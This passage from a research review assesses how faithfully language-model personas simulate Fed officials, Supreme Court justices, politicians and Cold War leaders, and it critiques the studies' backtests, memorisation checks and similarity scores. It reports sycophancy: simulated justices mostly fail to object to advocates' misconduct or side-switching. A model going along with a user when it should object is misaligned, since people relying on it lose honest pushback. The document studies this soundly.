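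Leakage could explain this drop, or the simulation may struggle when the committee moves slowly and irregularly. It was right on only 79% of decisions between 2015 and 2019, long before the cutoff. The six cuts in the later sample are too few to separate the two explanations. But the results don't support Kazinnik and Sinclair's statement that the backtest "is not driven by memorization".

Their argument from famous meetings is better, but it rules out only one kind of leakage. The personas got March 2020 wrong, which they would not have done if they had been copying remembered decisions. A model could still have a general memory that 2022 was a year of steep rises, which would help it choose the direction of a rate change but not the size. The simulation usually gets the direction right but makes the step too small, which fits that kind of memory as well as it fits forecasting without leakage.

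Hindsight can also enter through the persona. Kazinnik and Sinclair used economic figures as they stood before each meeting, but they don't describe a similar date limit for the biographies in the backtest. A biography written today may call an official a hawk because of votes cast after the simulated meeting. Comparing results before and after the training cutoff would not reveal this, because a biography written in 2026 can contain hindsight about meetings on either side of the cutoff. Kazinnik and Sinclair could have measured the biographies' contribution by running the same meetings with twelve unnamed officials. They don't report doing this, so the model default for these decisions is unknown.

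Kazinnik and Sinclair also knew the outcomes when they revised the system. The March version had an average error of 9.1 points and classified 77% of decisions correctly, and the July version classified 91% correctly. Forecasts they recorded on 10 April 2026 implied a cut in April and a rise in June, but the committee held rates both times. The revised system gets both meetings right, but they acknowledge that it does so only in retrospect. They have since begun to publish forecasts before each meeting, alongside prediction-market odds. The first, for July, was 3.583%, which correctly implied a hold, though always predicting a hold would also have been right that month.

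### Small steps where the committee took large ones

Kazinnik and Sinclair list the twelve meetings where the simulation missed by more than 25 basis points. At three of them, the actual decision was to hold the rate, but the simulation predicted a small move. At the other nine, the rate changed by at least 50 basis points, and one can calculate the simulated change from the rates they list.

| Meeting | Real change (basis points) | Simulated change (basis points) |
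|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | −75 | −35 |
| March 2008 | −75 | −40 |
| October 2008 | −50 | −100 |
| March 2020 | −100 | −34.5 |
| June 2022 | +75 | +35.5 |
| July 2022 | +75 | +37.5 |
| September 2022 | +75 | +22.5 |
| November 2022 | +75 | +25.5 |
| September 2024 | −50 | −4.5 |

Kazinnik and Sinclair's text describes the simulated rate rises of 2022 as 50-basis-point steps, but their figures show rises of 22.5 to 37.5 basis points, at most half the actual increases. The text also describes a simulated cut of 25 basis points in September 2024, the first change of course after the training cutoff. The figures show a change of 4.5 basis points, which the paper's scoring rule would count as a hold. October 2008 is the one exception to this pattern of smaller moves, as the simulation cut rates by twice as much as the committee did.

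The simulated rate was too low by an average of 15.8 basis points over all 13 meetings of the 2022–2023 hiking period, when the committee raised rates quickly to fight inflation. The list of the largest errors is weak evidence on its own, because such a list will naturally contain many large moves. The cause could be the cautious default seen in *ANIMASK*, where characters often acted too mildly when their persona called for force. It could also be the prompt, which illustrates the answer format with rates a quarter of a percentage point apart. Or it could be hedging, because a forecaster unsure whether the committee will move by 25 or 75 basis points can reduce the expected error by guessing something in between.

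Understating large rate changes hardly affects predictions of an average meeting, but it is a serious flaw when simulating a particular leader, because people usually want to know what that leader would do in an emergency. A simulation that turns a 100-basis-point emergency cut into a 35-basis-point one gets the direction right but misses how unusually large the cut was.

### The committee's decision and its members' views

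A simulated committee can be accurate as a whole even if some of its members are inaccurate, because their errors may cancel. Suppose the simulated committee has four doves, five members in the middle and three hawks. If a dove and a hawk swapped views, the median would stay in the middle, but the simulation would be wrong about both people.

Kazinnik and Sinclair's tests suggest that discussion between members adds nothing to accuracy. Combining the members' initial recommendations without discussion gave an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 8.3 with discussion. A mathematical voting model that started from the same recommendations had an error of 7.5. Discussion made the members agree more, and removing either the chair's opening or the first round raised dissent by about 40%. The accuracy must therefore come from the initial private recommendations, which combine persona, economic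 data and the committee's last statement, but no test separates their effects.

Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that the simulated committee's composition matters far more than its chair. In an invented scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, they replaced four of the twelve members with former officials known as hawks, or with four known as doves. After four meetings, the hawkish committee's rate was 168 basis points above the dovish committee's. Replacing Jerome Powell as chair with Kevin Warsh, who took over in 2026, moved the rate by only about 2 basis points, which was within the noise.

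The two experiments are hard to compare. One replaced four members with people chosen for their strong views, while the chair experiment replaced one member from the middle of the committee with another. The 168 points also built up over four linked meetings, whereas the chair experiment restarted from the real conditions of March 2026 each time. At the first of the four meetings, the incoming hawks and doves differed by 37 points on average. This shows that the personas affect the simulated decision, but a persona labelled "a hawk", with no name or biography, might have had the same effect.

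Warsh's persona shows how much a simulated recommendation can depend on the persona's description. Warsh has long argued that inflation is a policy choice, a hawkish position, but more recently he has favoured rate cuts. An earlier version of his persona, with a thinner description, recommended a rate of 3.38%, in effect a cut, while a later version with a fuller biography recommended 3.64%, in effect a hold. Kazinnik and Sinclair had expected the simulated Warsh to become more hawkish than the simulated Powell after an oil shock, but they found no reliable difference between the two chairs.

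Kazinnik and Sinclair also simulated political pressure. When only the chair knew of the president's demand for a 100-basis-point cut, the other members outvoted him and the rate did not change. When all the members knew of the demand, the rate fell by about 10 points, and a public demand for a 100-point rise raised it by about 12. Kazinnik and Sinclair interpret the public demand as a focal point that draws members together, but a language model may also move toward a number in its prompt for reasons unrelated to central bankers. The history they cite, Richard Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns, is a single case, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

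### Checking the members one by one

Kazinnik and Sinclair do not compare individual members' votes with the record. They also set the threshold for dissent so that simulated dissents would be about as frequent as real ones, which means a realistic frequency is not evidence of fidelity. For the 2026 meetings under Powell, they report 1.7 dissents per meeting, mostly by doves, in the text but 0.37, mostly by hawks, in one table. The two figures apparently come from different versions of the system.

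The real votes of 2026 allow a rough check of the simulation. In April the committee held the rate with four dissents, the most in 34 years according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) recorded that Stephen Miran wanted a cut. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan supported the hold but objected to wording that hinted at future cuts. The table compares the members' recorded positions with what their personas recommended before the simulated April discussion.

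| Member | Simulated recommendation | Recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Miran | Cut | Cut |
| Waller | Cut | Hold |
| Cook | Cut or hold, depending on the run | Hold |
| Kashkari | Cut or hold, depending on the run | Hold, against the hint of cuts |
| Hammack | Rise | Hold, against the hint of cuts |
| Logan | Usually a rise, sometimes a hold | Hold, against the hint of cuts |
| Bowman | Rise | Hold |
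| Powell, Williams, Barr, Jefferson, Paulson | Hold | Hold |

The simulation clearly matched six of the twelve members, and three more in some runs. A guess that everyone wanted to hold the rate would have matched eleven. The comparison is a little unfair, because officials sometimes vote for a decision that isn't their first choice, and their private preferences in April won't be known until the transcripts come out. The personas also varied little, falling into roughly three types. Nine of the twelve gave the same answer in all ten runs, and each time it was the current rate or about a quarter of a point above or below it.

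Some of the types were right. Miran wanted a cut, and Hammack and Logan were more hawkish than most of their colleagues. The clearest mistake is Kashkari, whom Kazinnik and Sinclair classify as a dove, perhaps because of a reputation from earlier in his career. But in April he was already objecting to a hint of cuts. In July he, Hammack and Logan voted to raise the rate, according to the official statement reprinted in Derivative Path's *FOMC Side by Side Comparison July 2026* (2026).

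Lisa Cook, whom the simulation also portrayed as a dove, joined Hammack in voting for a rise in October (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Her vote is weaker evidence against the simulation, because the simulated Cook had only spring data and a forecast that inflation would ease.

The simulation also overestimated open dissent. With Warsh as chair, it produced about 1.5 dissents per meeting, mostly from doves who wanted cuts. At Warsh's first real meeting as chair, in June, members voted 12–0 to hold rates (Federal Reserve, 2026). Yet Rugaber (2026) reported that almost half of the policymakers, including some without a vote that year, could support a rate increase later in the year. Policymakers were therefore divided despite the unanimous vote, and the division was more hawkish than the simulated one.

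A simulated member who votes only on a rate could not dissent for the reason Hammack did in April. In her *Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth Hammack* (2026), she explained that she agreed with the rate but not with wording that implied rate cuts had paused rather than ended. A month earlier, Holm-Hadulla had pointed out that central bankers decide on communication as well as rates, and that when a decision has more than one dimension, there may be no median position for a voting model to use. He also observed that all the personas receive the same information, whereas real officials read different sources and may form different beliefs.

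One study, *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), scored the votes of named members. It simulated the eight meetings of 2018 with five voting personas at each, and got six of the eight decisions right. Always predicting a hold would have got four right. Excluding Janet Yellen, who chaired only the January meeting, individual personas matched the real person's vote between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time. But all the real votes in the study were unanimous, so matching a member's vote meant matching the committee's decision, and a persona could not score higher by capturing something distinctive about its member.

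Some of the personas may also have contained the answer. The sample description of Powell for May 2018 includes the line "Viewpoint: Keep interest rates unchanged", and the committee did so. Seok and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o mini had been trained on text about the meetings, so they instructed it to forget them. After that, its answers about car sales in the Cleveland area, which had been correct, mostly conflicted with the Fed's report. But the instruction may have changed the model's answers without removing the knowledge, which could still have affected its votes.

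*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) correctly predicted 15 of 16 rate decisions from 2023 and 2024, including the size of the change. Its simulated committee has three voting personas, each representing a type of official rather than a named person, and Hou and colleagues scored each persona against the real committee's decision. The system also received the probabilities implied by futures markets, where traders bet on the next rate decision. Hou and colleagues report no score for those probabilities alone, so the result doesn't show what the personas added. The sample of 16 meetings is also small, and the real committee held the rate at nine of them.

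### Personas built from each member's own statements

Helm and Dassori come closer to testing individuals, because they gave each of 17 personas of Fed officials a separate collection of that official's statements. They used 30 questions about monetary policy to test whether a classifier could tell the personas apart. With only a biography in the prompt, the classifier picked the right persona 13% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing, and it did worse than guessing for five officials. Adding three retrieved statements per question raised the average to 48%, and the classifier identified the least recognisable persona 30% of the time.

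More text did not make a persona more distinctive. The classifier recognised Jeffrey Schmid of Kansas City, who had only 83 statements in the collection, 93% of the time, while Powell, who had 9,855, was among the hardest to recognise. Helm and Dassori suggest that chairs and governors tend to speak for the consensus. If so, a faithful persona of Powell should be hard to tell from his colleagues' personas, so a low score is not necessarily a fault.

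The personas also wrote much like the officials, though this result depends heavily on how much of the real statement they saw before completing it. With three retrieved statements, detectability was 0.23 when each persona saw the first half, not far above the floor of 0.15. It rose to 0.53 when each persona saw only the first quarter and had to supply more of the content.

To predict rate decisions, Helm and Dassori began each question with current inflation, unemployment and interest rates. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured how close each one was to a set of typically hawkish or dovish sentences. They averaged the results over all the personas to form an index, and a simple classifier, trained only on earlier meetings, used the index to forecast a rise, a cut or a hold.

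The index was right on 69% of the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, compared with 47% for always predicting a hold, which is a skill of about 0.4. It also beat a statistical model that used the same economic figures without personas, which scored 50%. But persistence scored 78%. Persistence by definition fails whenever the committee changes course, and the index got only two of those seven meetings right. It missed all six cuts. On meetings after the model's training cutoff, it did no better than always predicting a hold. This agrees with the pattern in *FOMC In Silico*, but the two studies are not independent evidence because they used closely related models and largely the same few meetings.

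When Helm and Dassori asked the personas directly whether they would raise, cut or hold, the votes were right only 53% of the time, because the personas nearly always chose to hold. Their answers about inflation and jobs were more informative about the next decision than their votes. Questions about what an official values separated hawks from doves better than questions about timing. This suggests that a persona can reproduce a person's general outlook and still choose the safe option when it has to decide.

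The outlook itself may also be out of date. Kashkari's persona drew only on meeting transcripts, which are released after five years, so its latest material was from 2020. It could not have included whatever made him vote for a rise in July 2026. Helm and Dassori also used personas of current officials for every past meeting, although only six of the roughly twelve people who voted in 2018 were among them.

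An index built from Powell's persona alone forecast 69% of meetings correctly, the same share as the index built from all 17 personas, even though the other 16 were recognisably different from his.

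## Speech and questioning: simulated justices and politicians

A Supreme Court justice's questions during an argument can reveal concerns that her vote alone does not. But speech is harder to score than a vote or an interest rate, because a justice could reasonably say many different things at any point. A simulated remark can differ from the real one without being a poor likeness. Researchers have therefore tended to ask whether simulated speech seems real, which is easier to measure but may not be the same as fidelity.

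### A simulated bench

Lawyers often prepare for an appeal in a moot court, a rehearsal in which other people play the judges and interrupt with hard questions. Well-funded clients sometimes hire former judges for this. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could play the judges for lawyers with less money. They used transcripts from 62 Supreme Court cases, argued in the first half of 2024 according to the main text, but in the court's 2024–2025 session according to the appendix. Both periods are after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so GPT-4o at least could not have memorised the arguments.

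The transcripts contained 168 sections, each starting with one advocate's opening statement and averaging 89 turns. At a chosen turn, the model received the facts of the case, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to write that justice's remark. Five models did this with three prompts. The first identified the justice only by name. The second added a short profile of the justice's philosophy and politics, which the researchers wrote by hand. The third used the same profile but told the model to humble top law students by calling out even their smallest errors.

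Three of the models also ran as agents that could take up to ten steps before answering. They could look up a justice's voting record and search both the case filings and background documents from the web. Zhang and colleagues mention no date limit for the web documents, so some of these documents may have discussed the argument the agent was simulating.

Law students and graduate researchers in AI and law then compared pairs of remarks and chose the more realistic one. They could also call a tie or mark both as bad. The candidates were the real remark and the output of eight simulators, and each candidate took part in 152 matches. The weighted win rate counts a tie as half a win:

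weighted win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / all matches

| Source of the remark | Wins | Losses | Ties | Both bad | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 72 | 31 | 25 | 24 | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 | 37 | 34 | 15 | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 46 | 31 | 13 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 41 | 26 | 23 | 49.3% |
| Real justice | 46 | 55 | 33 | 18 | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o, agent | 45 | 52 | 32 | 23 | 40.1% |
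| Qwen3 32B | 42 | 58 | 24 | 28 | 35.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 60 | 28 | 28 | 32.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 24 | 75 | 17 | 36 | 21.4% |

Four simulators scored higher than the real justices, but Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed them. The prompts told the models to probe the advocate's argument, whereas some of the justices' real remarks deal with logistics or procedure. A rater may prefer a simulator's pointed legal question to the neutral comment the justice actually made, in which case the simulator scores higher for departing from the record.

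The win rates also compare each candidate with the whole field, which included some weak simulators. Each candidate's 152 matches were spread over eight opponents, an average of 19 per opponent, so the best simulator was probably compared with the real remark only 19 times. Across all eight opponents, the real remarks won 46 matches and lost 55, a split that chance could easily produce. The ratings therefore suggest only that these raters, none of whom had argued before an appeals court, could not reliably tell real remarks from simulated ones.

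### Simulated justices who do not object

Zhang and colleagues also tried to provoke the simulated justices. GPT-4o wrote 150 outrageous replies for the advocates. Fifty breached courtroom decorum, 50 made political remarks contrary to the justice's known views, and 50 conceded much of the advocate's case. Each simulator had to respond as the justice, and Qwen3 32B classified whether the response objected to the advocate's reply.

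Even the best simulators objected to breaches of decorum less than 40% of the time. Every simulator objected to political provocation and switching sides less than 10% of the time, and only the Gemini versions objected to any meaningful extent. In one example, an advocate who was asked about the law in 1946 suggested that everyone start wearing fedoras and smoking cigars in court. The justice played by Llama rebuked the advocate for flippancy, while the one played by GPT-4o ignored the remark and politely asked about the wording of the rule.

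Zhang and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the person it is talking to when it should object. The prompts may also be partly responsible. Two of the three made fleshing out the advocate's argument the top priority, and a model following that instruction would naturally continue discussing the law. But GPT-4o responded to the fedora remark under the prompt with an instruction to humble the students, so the wording can't fully explain the behavior.

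The figures are also less exact than they look. The researchers assumed that a justice would object to these provocations, but no real justice heard them, and an experienced judge might well ignore political bait. Some of the classifications are questionable too. In one response counted as a failure, Gemini's simulated justice asked whether the government still held the position it had argued "until a moment ago". The simulated justice had caught the advocate switching sides and demanded an explanation, which is arguably what a good judge would do. The result on decorum is more convincing, because few people would dispute that a judge should react to open mockery.

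The models could object to faulty logic. Zhang and colleagues planted ten types of error in advocates' replies, such as treating a correlation as a cause. The best models challenged more than 80% of the errors for seven of the ten types, especially when the prompt told them to look for mistakes. Their failure to object to misconduct therefore probably reflects a tendency to return to the legal question whatever the advocate does, more than an inability to object.

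A sycophantic simulation can also be hostile in tone. The simulators tended to ask more competitive questions than the real justices did, probably because they raised a substantive legal point at every turn, while real arguments often begin with neutral questions about facts and procedure. A lawyer who practised with one would face tougher legal questioning than in court but get little practice in handling a rebuke. This is a serious gap in a simulated authority figure, because much of the job consists of refusing, reprimanding and overruling people. The characters in *ANIMASK* were similarly too mild. All five models in the moot-court study date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may object more readily.

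### Which justice is asking

The simulators also asked fewer types of question than the justices did. One classification sorts remarks by purpose, such as seeking background, testing a rule's implications, criticising the advocate, signalling to another justice or joking. The justices' remarks were spread fairly widely over these purposes, but the simulators mostly criticised the advocate or tested implications, and almost never joked or spoke to their colleagues. The simulators' range was also narrower under two other classifications.

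A realistic mix of questions doesn't guarantee a good simulation. When questions were classified by purpose, the gpt-oss-120b agent's mix was closest to the justices', but the agent had the lowest win rate. Raters complained that it often confused which side the advocate represented.

As a group, the simulated justices were fairly good at predicting which issues would come up in an argument. For 30 sections, each simulator generated three questions for each of the nine justices from the opening statement alone. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues raised in the real argument. When a question had to address every part of an issue, the best simulator covered 41%. This is useful to a lawyer preparing for the court's questions. But the test pools the questions of all nine personas, so a simulator gets full credit if its simulated Thomas asks a question that Kagan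 really asked.

There is little evidence about how faithfully models simulate individual justices. Adding the profile of the justice's philosophy and politics did not noticeably change the tone of the questions. The name may already have supplied the information in the profile, or neither may have had much effect. A version with an unnamed justice would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They did find that GPT-4o gave Chief Justice Roberts a larger share of neutral questions than Justice Alito, which matches earlier research on the two men. The study did not test whether simulated remarks fit the named justice better than they fit other justices.

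### How models decide the court's cases

A model that asks plausible questions as a simulated justice may still vote according to its own leanings. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, updated 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 40 models to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. The prompt told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge but did not name one. The answers therefore show each model's default votes, which should be the baseline for scoring its simulation of a particular justice.

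The researchers had individual justices' votes for 1,444 of the cases. They used a statistical model to place justices and language models along a single line, in the positions that best explain who votes with whom. They fixed Antonin Scalia toward the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg toward the liberal end. Every language model they plotted was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, the court's moderate conservatives. Kavanaugh, Barrett and Gorsuch were also closer to the centre than Roberts, so a language model to the left of Roberts is not necessarily to the left of every conservative justice.

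Some models came out further left than Justice Jackson, but several of these were very small. One, Llama 3.2 1B, also changed its answers when the researchers reordered the options in the prompt, so its position may mean little. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, because many of the court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. The models' leaning therefore matters mainly in divided cases, where people most want to know how a particular justice will vote.

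A conservative justice's persona has to reverse many of the model's default answers to score well, while a liberal justice's persona can score well without changing any. Suppose Justices Thomas and Kagan disagree on 100 cases, and the model's default sides with Kagan in 80. A Kagan persona that never changes the default is right 80% of the time and has a skill of 0. A Thomas persona that improves on the default's 20% to reach 60% has a skill of 0.5, but looks like the worse simulation if judged by accuracy alone. Simulations of right-wing legislators have the same problem because the models lean left in parliamentary votes.

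Models' memory of past cases complicates this default. Without a profile of the justice, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested sided with the court's majority in about 90% of cases. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the majority in only 57%, and the researchers attribute the difference to recall of the published outcomes. Recall should bring a model's answers closer to the votes of Roberts and Kennedy, who were usually in the majority. The models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested were still to the left of both, so they may lean further left in new cases, where there is no outcome to recall. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

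If it is right, backtests will overstate how accurately models simulate some conservatives. A simulated Alito may look accurate in cases where he joined the majority only because the model has memorized the outcome. When the real Alito dissented from a liberal ruling, the memorized outcome and the model's liberal leaning would both push the simulation away from his vote.

Describing a justice's legal philosophy may counter the default better than a political label does. One of the fourteen dimensions in Zheng and colleagues' profiles is close to ordinary party politics. In one version of their test, the full profile raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and the profile without the political dimension still raised it by 10.1 points. This suggests that "a conservative justice" is a poorer description than one that covers views on precedent, statutory text and deference to government. It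 does not show that ideology is unimportant, because the other thirteen dimensions overlap with politics to some extent.

The leftward leaning seems to come largely from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues gave three families of models policy questions from two surveys of American voters, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training, and all of them moved left after it, to positions near those of strong Democrats. These were survey questions, though, and a model's leaning can change with its role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the models nearest the centre when it acted as a judge but among the most liberal when it acted as a voter. A researcher who needs the default leaning of a simulated justice should therefore measure it on court cases.

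A model's default can differ from a justice in more than politics. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o was indifferent to how sympathetic a defendant was, and their tests of numerous other models largely confirmed this. The moot-court profile of Justice Jackson describes her as attentive to the needs of vulnerable people, so simulating her may require overcoming that indifference, even though her politics are closer to the default than Alito's are.

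### Imitations that seem more authentic than the original

The moot-court raters judged how realistic a remark seemed, which can differ greatly from how faithful it is, as an earlier British study shows. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, broadcast between 2020 and 2022. They had ChatGPT answer each question as the panellist who had been asked it. Half of the panellists were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists and medical experts.

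A representative sample of 948 British people rated the real and imitated answers. Some saw one answer at a time, while others compared the two side by side. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the imitation scored higher.

| Rating | One answer at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Relevance | 1.23 | 0.84 |

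The real answer is authentic by definition, so if an imitation scores higher for authenticity, the rating must reflect something other than closeness to the person. Raters were probably responding partly to polish, since the panellists were speaking live on television and ChatGPT was not. The imitations used phrases such as "I think" far less often than the real speakers did, had a more varied vocabulary, and repeated more of the words in the question.

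Respondents evidently considered whether an answer suited the speaker, as well as how polished it was. In a control condition, Herbold and colleagues attributed real answers to a randomly chosen public figure and showed that person's biography. Authenticity ratings fell by 0.46 standard deviations compared with the correct attribution. Respondents were judging whether such a person might say that kind of thing, and a model can pass that test with information about a politician's party and public image, even if it has none about the politician's view on the question.

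The content of the answers supports this interpretation. Respondents judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer and only about a third to be similar. Authenticity ratings were almost unrelated to similarity (correlation −0.16), so an imitated politician could take a different position from the real one and seem just as genuine. The authenticity rating is therefore close to useless for anyone using a simulation to predict what a leader will say.

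A program did much better than the public at spotting the imitations, so imitations that seem authentic to most people could still be easy for a program to detect. In preliminary work, Herbold and colleagues found that a language model could tell real answers from imitated ones with 89% accuracy. If the two kinds were equally common, that gives a high detectability of 1 − 0.11/0.5 = 0.78.

### Friends as judges

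People who know the subject personally should be harder to fool than television viewers. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game to test this. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two hidden players. One is supposed to be someone the interrogator knows, and the other imitates that person. They discuss how to handle an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then decides which player is the real person.

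The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends. The interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than chance. The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the lead author, drawing on 434,085 messages from ten years of chats, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Few historical leaders have left such a detailed record of their private conversations.

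The interrogators in the second study were the lead author's friends, and they did not know that an AI was taking part. They chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with another friend at imitating the lead author, and they chose the lead author in 13 of 20 rounds when the AI competed with him. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been unable to tell the AI from the lead author or may have been quite good at it.

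Friends passed for one another in 13 of the 30 all-human rounds, but this does not show that they could predict each other's votes or decisions in a crisis. A short conversation about an elephant gives people few chances to reveal what makes them different. A simulated leader may likewise pass a similar test only because the test is easy.

The friends noticed more specific weaknesses, including too many emojis, repeated stock phrases and a favourite expression used too early in the conversation, all of which exaggerated real habits. One interrogator called the other player incompetent and grew suspicious when the insult got no reaction, because the real man "would've pushed back". This resembles the simulated justices' failure to object, but the prompt told the AI to stay on topic, which Wellyanto and colleagues think could explain the missing disagreement just as well.

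Who is judging also affects how hard it is to pass. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier test, also based on a decade of one person's messages, in which current methods failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Almost everyone who judges a simulated Kennedy today is a stranger to him. Former aides or law clerks would be better judges of more recent figures, though the Personal Imitation Game suggests that even they would need to see more than a few minutes of conversation.

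### Language models as judges of fidelity

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model do the scoring, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen3 32B. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge whether a reply fits an assigned persona. The personas were personality traits, such as high agreeableness, and social roles, not named people.

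On an easy set of dialogues, GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, scored replies higher for the trait they expressed than for the opposite trait 97% of the time. On a harder set, each correct match competed with two near misses, such as a reply that expressed a different trait in the same situation. GPT-5.4 ranked the correct match first only 44.6% of the time, or 46.6% when the prompt asked it to reason through the answer, compared with a third for random ranking.

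Llama 3.1 put the correct match first in only 3.9% of the hard cases, far less often than random ranking would, probably because the judges gave scores from 1 to 5 and a tie for first place counted as a failure. When Li and colleagues compared the replies in pairs and gave half a point for a tie, Llama scored 58% and GPT-5.4 scored 79%, against 50% for guessing. Judges also gave noticeably different results when the scale ran to 7, and the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output affected them too. Fidelity scores from different models or scales therefore can't safely be compared.

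Li and colleagues got better results by replacing the overall score with three narrower questions about the reply's purpose, how the speaker treats the other person, and the style. For each question, the method takes the probability that the judge model assigns to "fits the persona", then averages the three. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, this raised the share of hard cases in which the correct match ranked first from 36.5% to 68.2%. Some of the gain comes from the fact that probabilities rarely tie, but the score on pairs also rose, from 72% to 81%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

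A judge model that can tell Kagan from Alito may still be unable to tell her from a more similar colleague such as Sotomayor, and it may share the simulator's mistaken ideas about all three. Researchers could check this with court transcripts by removing the names from remarks Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson made at similar points in an argument and counting how often the judge model picks out Kagan's. If it can't identify her real remarks, its score for a simulated Kagan is little evidence that the simulation is faithful.

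## Re-enactments of historical crises

In a crisis, a leader makes several decisions within days, each depending on how the other side responded to the last. Researchers can re-enact a past crisis by having language models play both sides and comparing the result with history. This could show whether a simulated leader stays in character as events change, which simulating a single vote or rate decision can't. However, most of these re-enactments simulate countries more than people, and the models have usually been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended.

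### A script for the Cuban Missile Crisis

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, built a system that designs social simulations automatically, and their main test was the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The user makes a request, and the system then works through five steps:

1. GPT-4o, as the screenwriter, drafts several scripts. Each contains a goal, a list of influencing factors, the outcomes to measure, the settings to try and a storyline.
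2. Copies of GPT-5 mini, as directors, check each part of a script and send faulty parts back for revision. A panel of models then scores the scripts and picks one.
3. The system creates the actors, giving each one background knowledge, goals and an emotional state that responds to events.
4. On each simulated day, the actors read the situation, reason about it, make a plan and act.
5. A director monitors the performance. If events depart from the storyline, it introduces a "correction event" to bring them back.

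The re-enactment had only two actors, the United States and the Soviet Union, so the American actor had to represent Kennedy, his advisers and his navy. Only three of the winning script's 29 influencing factors describe the American leader's character. In the setting meant to match history, his risk tolerance is 0.5, his hostility 0.3 and his transparency 0.6, values that would suit many moderate presidents.

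To score the simulation, Guo and colleagues listed a historical action for each of ten dates, including Kennedy's choice of a blockade over air strikes on 20 October, his televised address on 22 October and the secret deal on 28 October. The simulated actions scored 53.50 for similarity to the historical ones when compared using Sentence-BERT embeddings, and 72.50 when GPT-5 mini judged the similarity directly. The simulated crisis, like the real one, ended peacefully with relations still tense.

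### How far the script steers the actors

The correction events make this agreement hard to interpret. If the American actor ordered an air strike on 20 October, the monitor could introduce an event that led back to a blockade. The actor's later decisions would then match the record partly because the monitor had steered the simulation back to it. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the monitor intervened or how the actors scored without it.

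The storyline also came from a model with knowledge of the history. The researchers kept adjusting their request after seeing results, and in the final version they asked for a first set of runs that would reconstruct the historical events "as accurately as possible". The script also set some of the tension in advance. The simulated probability of war rose briefly on 19 October and again on 23 and 24 October, when new events were scheduled.

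When Guo and colleagues removed the directors' review of the scripts, the GPT-5 mini score fell from 72.50 to 51.40, which shows that the script matters a great deal. Only 43% of the unreviewed scripts were complete and correctly formatted, compared with 97% of the reviewed ones, so the actors may have done worse because many of their scripts were defective. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of steering during the performance. A direct test of that effect would keep the same script, switch off the correction events and hide the storyline from the actors.

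### What a similarity score measures

Guo and colleagues also simulated the crisis with a Kennedy who had to take a hard line throughout. In that run, small-scale fighting broke out on 23 and 24 October, and the crisis ended in limited conflict. The table compares it with the original run and with two versions that gave the actors less background.

| Version | Sentence-BERT | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
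| Full system | 53.50 | 72.50 |
| Hardline Kennedy | 50.88 | 66.30 |
| No emotional states or specialist knowledge | not reported | 63.2 |
| Identity label only | not reported | 42.1 |

The simulation scored about 6 points lower on the GPT-5 mini scale when it went to war, and 30 points lower when it lost all the background. The score must therefore depend heavily on how detailed and historically flavoured the text is, and much less on what the leader decided. Admittedly, the hardline run may have followed history for the first week, and an average over ten dates hides a single disastrous departure. But anyone simulating a president would most want to know about that departure.

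Embeddings are especially poor at separating a decision from its wording. "Kennedy orders a blockade and rejects an air strike" and "Kennedy orders an air strike and rejects a blockade" contain the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. GPT-5 mini can probably tell them apart, but its single score still mixes the decision with the wording. Guo and colleagues also report no baseline for either score. They could have measured one by comparing each simulated action with the historical action for a different date. If that gave 45 on Sentence-BERT, a score of 53.50 would look much less impressive.

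A simulation can also produce similar text while following a different policy. On 27 October, Kennedy replied publicly to the milder of two Soviet proposals, while his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. A simulated Kennedy who sent the same public reply but refused the private concession would closely match the listed action but might not have ended the crisis. A better method would be to list the options open to the president at each point and have historians record which one the simulation chose, without telling them which model or persona made the choice.

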